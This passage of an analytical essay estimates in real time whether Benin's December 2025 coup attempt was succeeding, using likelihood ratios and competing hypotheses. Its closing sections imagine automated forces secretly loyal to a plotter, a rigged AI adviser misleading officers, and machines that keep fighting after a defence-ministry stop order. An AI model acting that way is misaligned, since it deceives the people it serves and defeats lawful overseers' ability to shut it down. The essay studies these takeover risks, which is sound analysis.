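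The strikes still deserve some weight of their own because the plotters probably did not expect them. Obasi points out in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that the regional bloc ECOWAS had failed to stop or reverse takeovers in five member states since 2020. Tigri had good reason to think it would fail again.

### Claims and silences

Both sides made claims they would have made whether or not the coup was succeeding. The soldiers spoke for "the army" although they were a small part of it. A government spokesman told AP that everything was fine. France, the African Union and ECOWAS condemned the soldiers the same day, but they routinely condemn successful coups too. The plotters were still armed and holding hostages when Seidou announced that the army had foiled the attempt. He turned out to be right, but a minister had strong reasons to announce it early.

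Eleven days later, Talon told reporters, "This is not really a coup d'état," and blamed a few rogue soldiers, according to SaharaReporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025). But soldiers who attack the president's residence and proclaim a new head of state have attempted a coup by any usual definition, and a president who has just survived one has an obvious interest in downplaying it.

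By midday no general had publicly backed Tigri, and a missing statement is easier to overlook than a claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a senior commander endorses the plotters by midday in half of the successful coups led by junior officers and in 10% of the failed ones. The likelihood ratio for no endorsement is then 50/90, or about 0.56, which would lower the midday estimate from 12% to 7%.

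But Talon had not appeared either. If the president is still out of sight at midday in 80% of successful coups and 50% of failed ones, his absence has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raises the estimate back to 11%. These two pieces of evidence move the estimate in opposite directions, so someone who noticed only one would have drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

A missing sign of loyalty can have an innocent explanation. General Fructueux Gbaguidi, the chief of the general staff, was out of the country on the day, according to *Attempted coup in Cotonou* (Djogbénou, 2025). He says he coordinated the response from abroad. An observer who took his failure to appear beside loyal troops as a sign of a split would have been misled. It helps to check whether someone could have given a sign before treating its absence as evidence.

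Two other generals were silent because the plotters had abducted them, according to the government's account reported in *Benin* (Ford, 2025). They were General Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff, and Faizou Gomina, who held the same post in the National Guard. Failing to reach them by phone was real evidence that the plot was serious, but not that it had succeeded.

### Checking the estimate with competing hypotheses

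Intelligence agencies have long used a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to catch errors of this kind. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, giving little attention to evidence that fits them all. The analyst tries to eliminate explanations and keeps the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

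At midday in Cotonou, there were at least four possible explanations: the coup was succeeding, it was failing, the army had split and a long fight lay ahead, or the soldiers were mutineers who wanted better treatment and had no serious plan to govern. The aides' assurances fit all four, so they are nearly useless as evidence. The proclamation of a new president counts against a mere mutiny, and the lost signal counts against a successful coup. The gunfire at midday counts against the government's claim to be in full control, but it does not distinguish a failing coup from a split army. The best evidence for distinguishing those two would be whether any garrison outside Cotonou had joined Tigri, and none was known to have.

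This exercise includes the possibility of a long fight, which the calculation left out because it had only two outcomes. But the method has no way to include a base rate and no rule for turning a grid of judgments into a probability. It can also count one source many times, since five versions of the same AFP quotation could fill five rows.

The experimental evidence is discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave intelligence analysts a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Some had just trained in the method and used it, while others from the same cohort worked however they liked. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped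 some of the steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias.

These were artificial problems with no deadline and no one lying, so they don't prove that the method is useless in a coup. In the 2018 experiment, the average error did fall, by 61%, when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. A newsroom or an embassy could copy this in a few minutes by having several people write down their estimates separately before discussing them. It would probably gain more from that than from filling in a grid, although the grid is still a reasonable way to check that nobody has forgotten an explanation.

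### When a forecast changes the result

A lieutenant colonel was put on trial after he concluded that morning that the coup had succeeded. He told the court that he had noticed suspicious movements and phoned Issa and Gomina, who did not answer, and that he reached his conclusion when he then saw an armoured vehicle in his street. At about nine he wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" in a WhatsApp group that included Tigri and several other officers. He said that Tigri considered him a supporter of Talon and that he feared for his life, according to Benin Web TV (2026).

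Benin Web TV's *CRIET* (2026) reports that he said at a later hearing that Tigri had also written to ask him for reinforcements. He dismissed that message as a diversion, but Tigri would have had less need to ask if he had been winning. According to Benin Web TV's account of the July hearing, he also says that he phoned the deputy chief of staff during the events to report his exchanges with Tigri. If that is true, he congratulated Tigri and informed on him on the same day. The court adjourned the case until October 2026. All this is a defendant's testimony, but he closely resembles the officer in Singh's account.

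His message could also have influenced other officers in the group, because those who knew him as a loyalist would have learned that he thought Talon was finished. Any published estimate can have the same effect on a larger scale.

Suppose a plot succeeds 90% of the time if most officers expect it to succeed and 10% of the time if they don't, and that a trusted forecast above 60% convinces them. Publishing a forecast of 70% would then make the true chance 90%, while publishing 40% would make it 10%. Either forecaster would usually seem to have been right, so a good record would not show whether a forecaster is perceptive or just influential. Only forecasts of 10% and 90% would still be accurate after people had read them, and the evidence gives no basis for choosing between them.

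This example is extreme, since most officers have better information than a foreign newspaper. But the European Union source who told Reuters in 2016 that he could hardly imagine the Turkish plotters failing was helping them, whatever he intended. Saying nothing can also help plotters. At nine in the morning Tigri's men still held the television station, so an officer in the north of Benin with no other reports would have heard only their side.

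It is probably safer for journalists and foreign governments to publish what they have seen, with names, places and times, and to leave out the percentage. A report such as "AFP's correspondent found no soldiers at the airport" can also sway an officer, but it gives him a reason he can check. A private briefing to a minister can include the percentage because it creates much less common knowledge.

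Benin's courts have made such evidence scarcer. In May 2026, a court sentenced a police officer to five years in prison for a WhatsApp message he wrote on the day of the attempt. According to Benin Web TV, he had advised against taking risks for the Beninese because they would applaud a successful attempt and condemn a failed one. The court treated this as implicit support for the plotters. People who expect prison for such a remark will say nothing during the next attempt until the result is clear, so observers will lose one of their few sources on opinion inside the security forces.

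### The same day with machines, or with one adviser

Now suppose that automated forces had done most of the fighting in Cotonou, or that the soldiers were human but most officers took advice from a single AI system that plotters might have rigged. The public reports could still have been the same. The table repeats the calculation with ratios that reflect how much each report still depends on people choosing sides. These ratios are again illustrative.

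| Report | Human forces | Automated forces | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lieutenant colonel leads | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| His men speak on state television | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gunfire near the residence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Aides say the president is safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The television signal goes off | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A minister says the attempt has failed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
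| **Chance of success at midday** | **12%** | **32%** | **27%** |
| Nigerian aircraft bomb the camp | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Talon speaks on television | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Chance of success that evening** | **1%** | **9%** | **3%** |

With automated forces, the ratio for rank moves furthest towards one, because a lieutenant colonel who controlled the machines would not need other officers to follow him. Losing the television signal also harms the plotters less. The midday estimate rises from 12% to 32%, even though there is no new evidence that the plotters are strong. It rises because the indicators are less informative, so the estimate stays closer to the starting figure. That figure is itself doubtful for an AI-enabled attempt.

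The fight at the residence would have changed most in an AI-enabled attempt. The Republican Guard won a battle that people nearby could hear. If the guard had consisted of machines secretly loyal to Tigri, they might have let him in without a shot, and the statement the eight men read would have announced a real victory. The absence of gunfire would have been outsiders' only sign that the coup had succeeded.

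Trying the off-switch could make up for much of the loss. Suppose the machines obey the defence ministry's order to stop in 5% of attempts that will succeed and 50% of those that will fail. If they stop, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the midday figure falls from 32% to about 5%. If they carry on, the ratio is 1.9 and the figure rises to 48%. Their carrying on should count for less in the first hour, because a shutdown can take time to work. OpenAI needed days to stop all of its own agents in July 2026.

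If the units had all relied on one AI adviser, observers would have seen much the same human behaviour but could have learned less from it. Tévoédjrè told AFP that other units had spontaneously come to the guard's support. Had those units all followed the same adviser, observers could have learned little more from their support than from a single unit's. If the plotters had rigged the adviser, all of those units might have stayed in barracks.

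The lieutenant colonel who phoned two generals and got no answer would presumably have asked the adviser next. If it had told him the coup had succeeded, the armoured vehicle in his street would have seemed to confirm it. Talon's broadcast keeps its full ratio of 0.2 in that column because it would reach officers without passing through the adviser. The broadcast would help the government more if it came before noon.

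### The indicators compared

The ratings in the last table are judgments based on the cases, except those for rank and the leader's capture, which are supported by counts of past attempts. "Speed" means how soon an outside observer could usually know. Several of the best indicators in human coups lose most of their value when forces are automated. The indicator in the last row gains the most value, but it is the only one that no real attempt has tested.

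| Indicator | Diagnostic value | Cost of faking | Speed | Value when forces are automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous claim of victory or control | None | Very low | Minutes | None |
| Rank and position of the plotters' leader | High | Medium: anyone can use a general's name or image | Minutes to two days | Low |
| Capture of the president | High, but less so in the first hours | High if independent people have seen him | Hours | Medium, while people still wait for his orders |
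| Side taken by the presidential guard | High | High | Minutes if it fights, hours if it changes sides | Medium: shows who controls it, but only once it acts |
| Named commander outside the plot declares a side | High before the result is clear, low afterwards | Low on video, high if his troops act | Hours | Low |
| Plotters hold the state broadcaster | Low | High | Minutes | Very low |
| Opponents still have a channel that most people follow | Medium | High | About an hour | Low |
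| Legislature or court rules and officials obey | High | High | Hours to weeks | Depends on whether the machines put the law first |
| Bloodshed | Low once rank is known | Medium | Minutes | Very low |
| Crowds in the street | Low to medium | Low online, high in person | Hours | Low |
| Foreign forces fight for one side | Medium | High | Hours | Medium |
| Lawful overseers can stop the machines | Does not apply to human forces | High if reporters can watch | Hours to days | Probably high |
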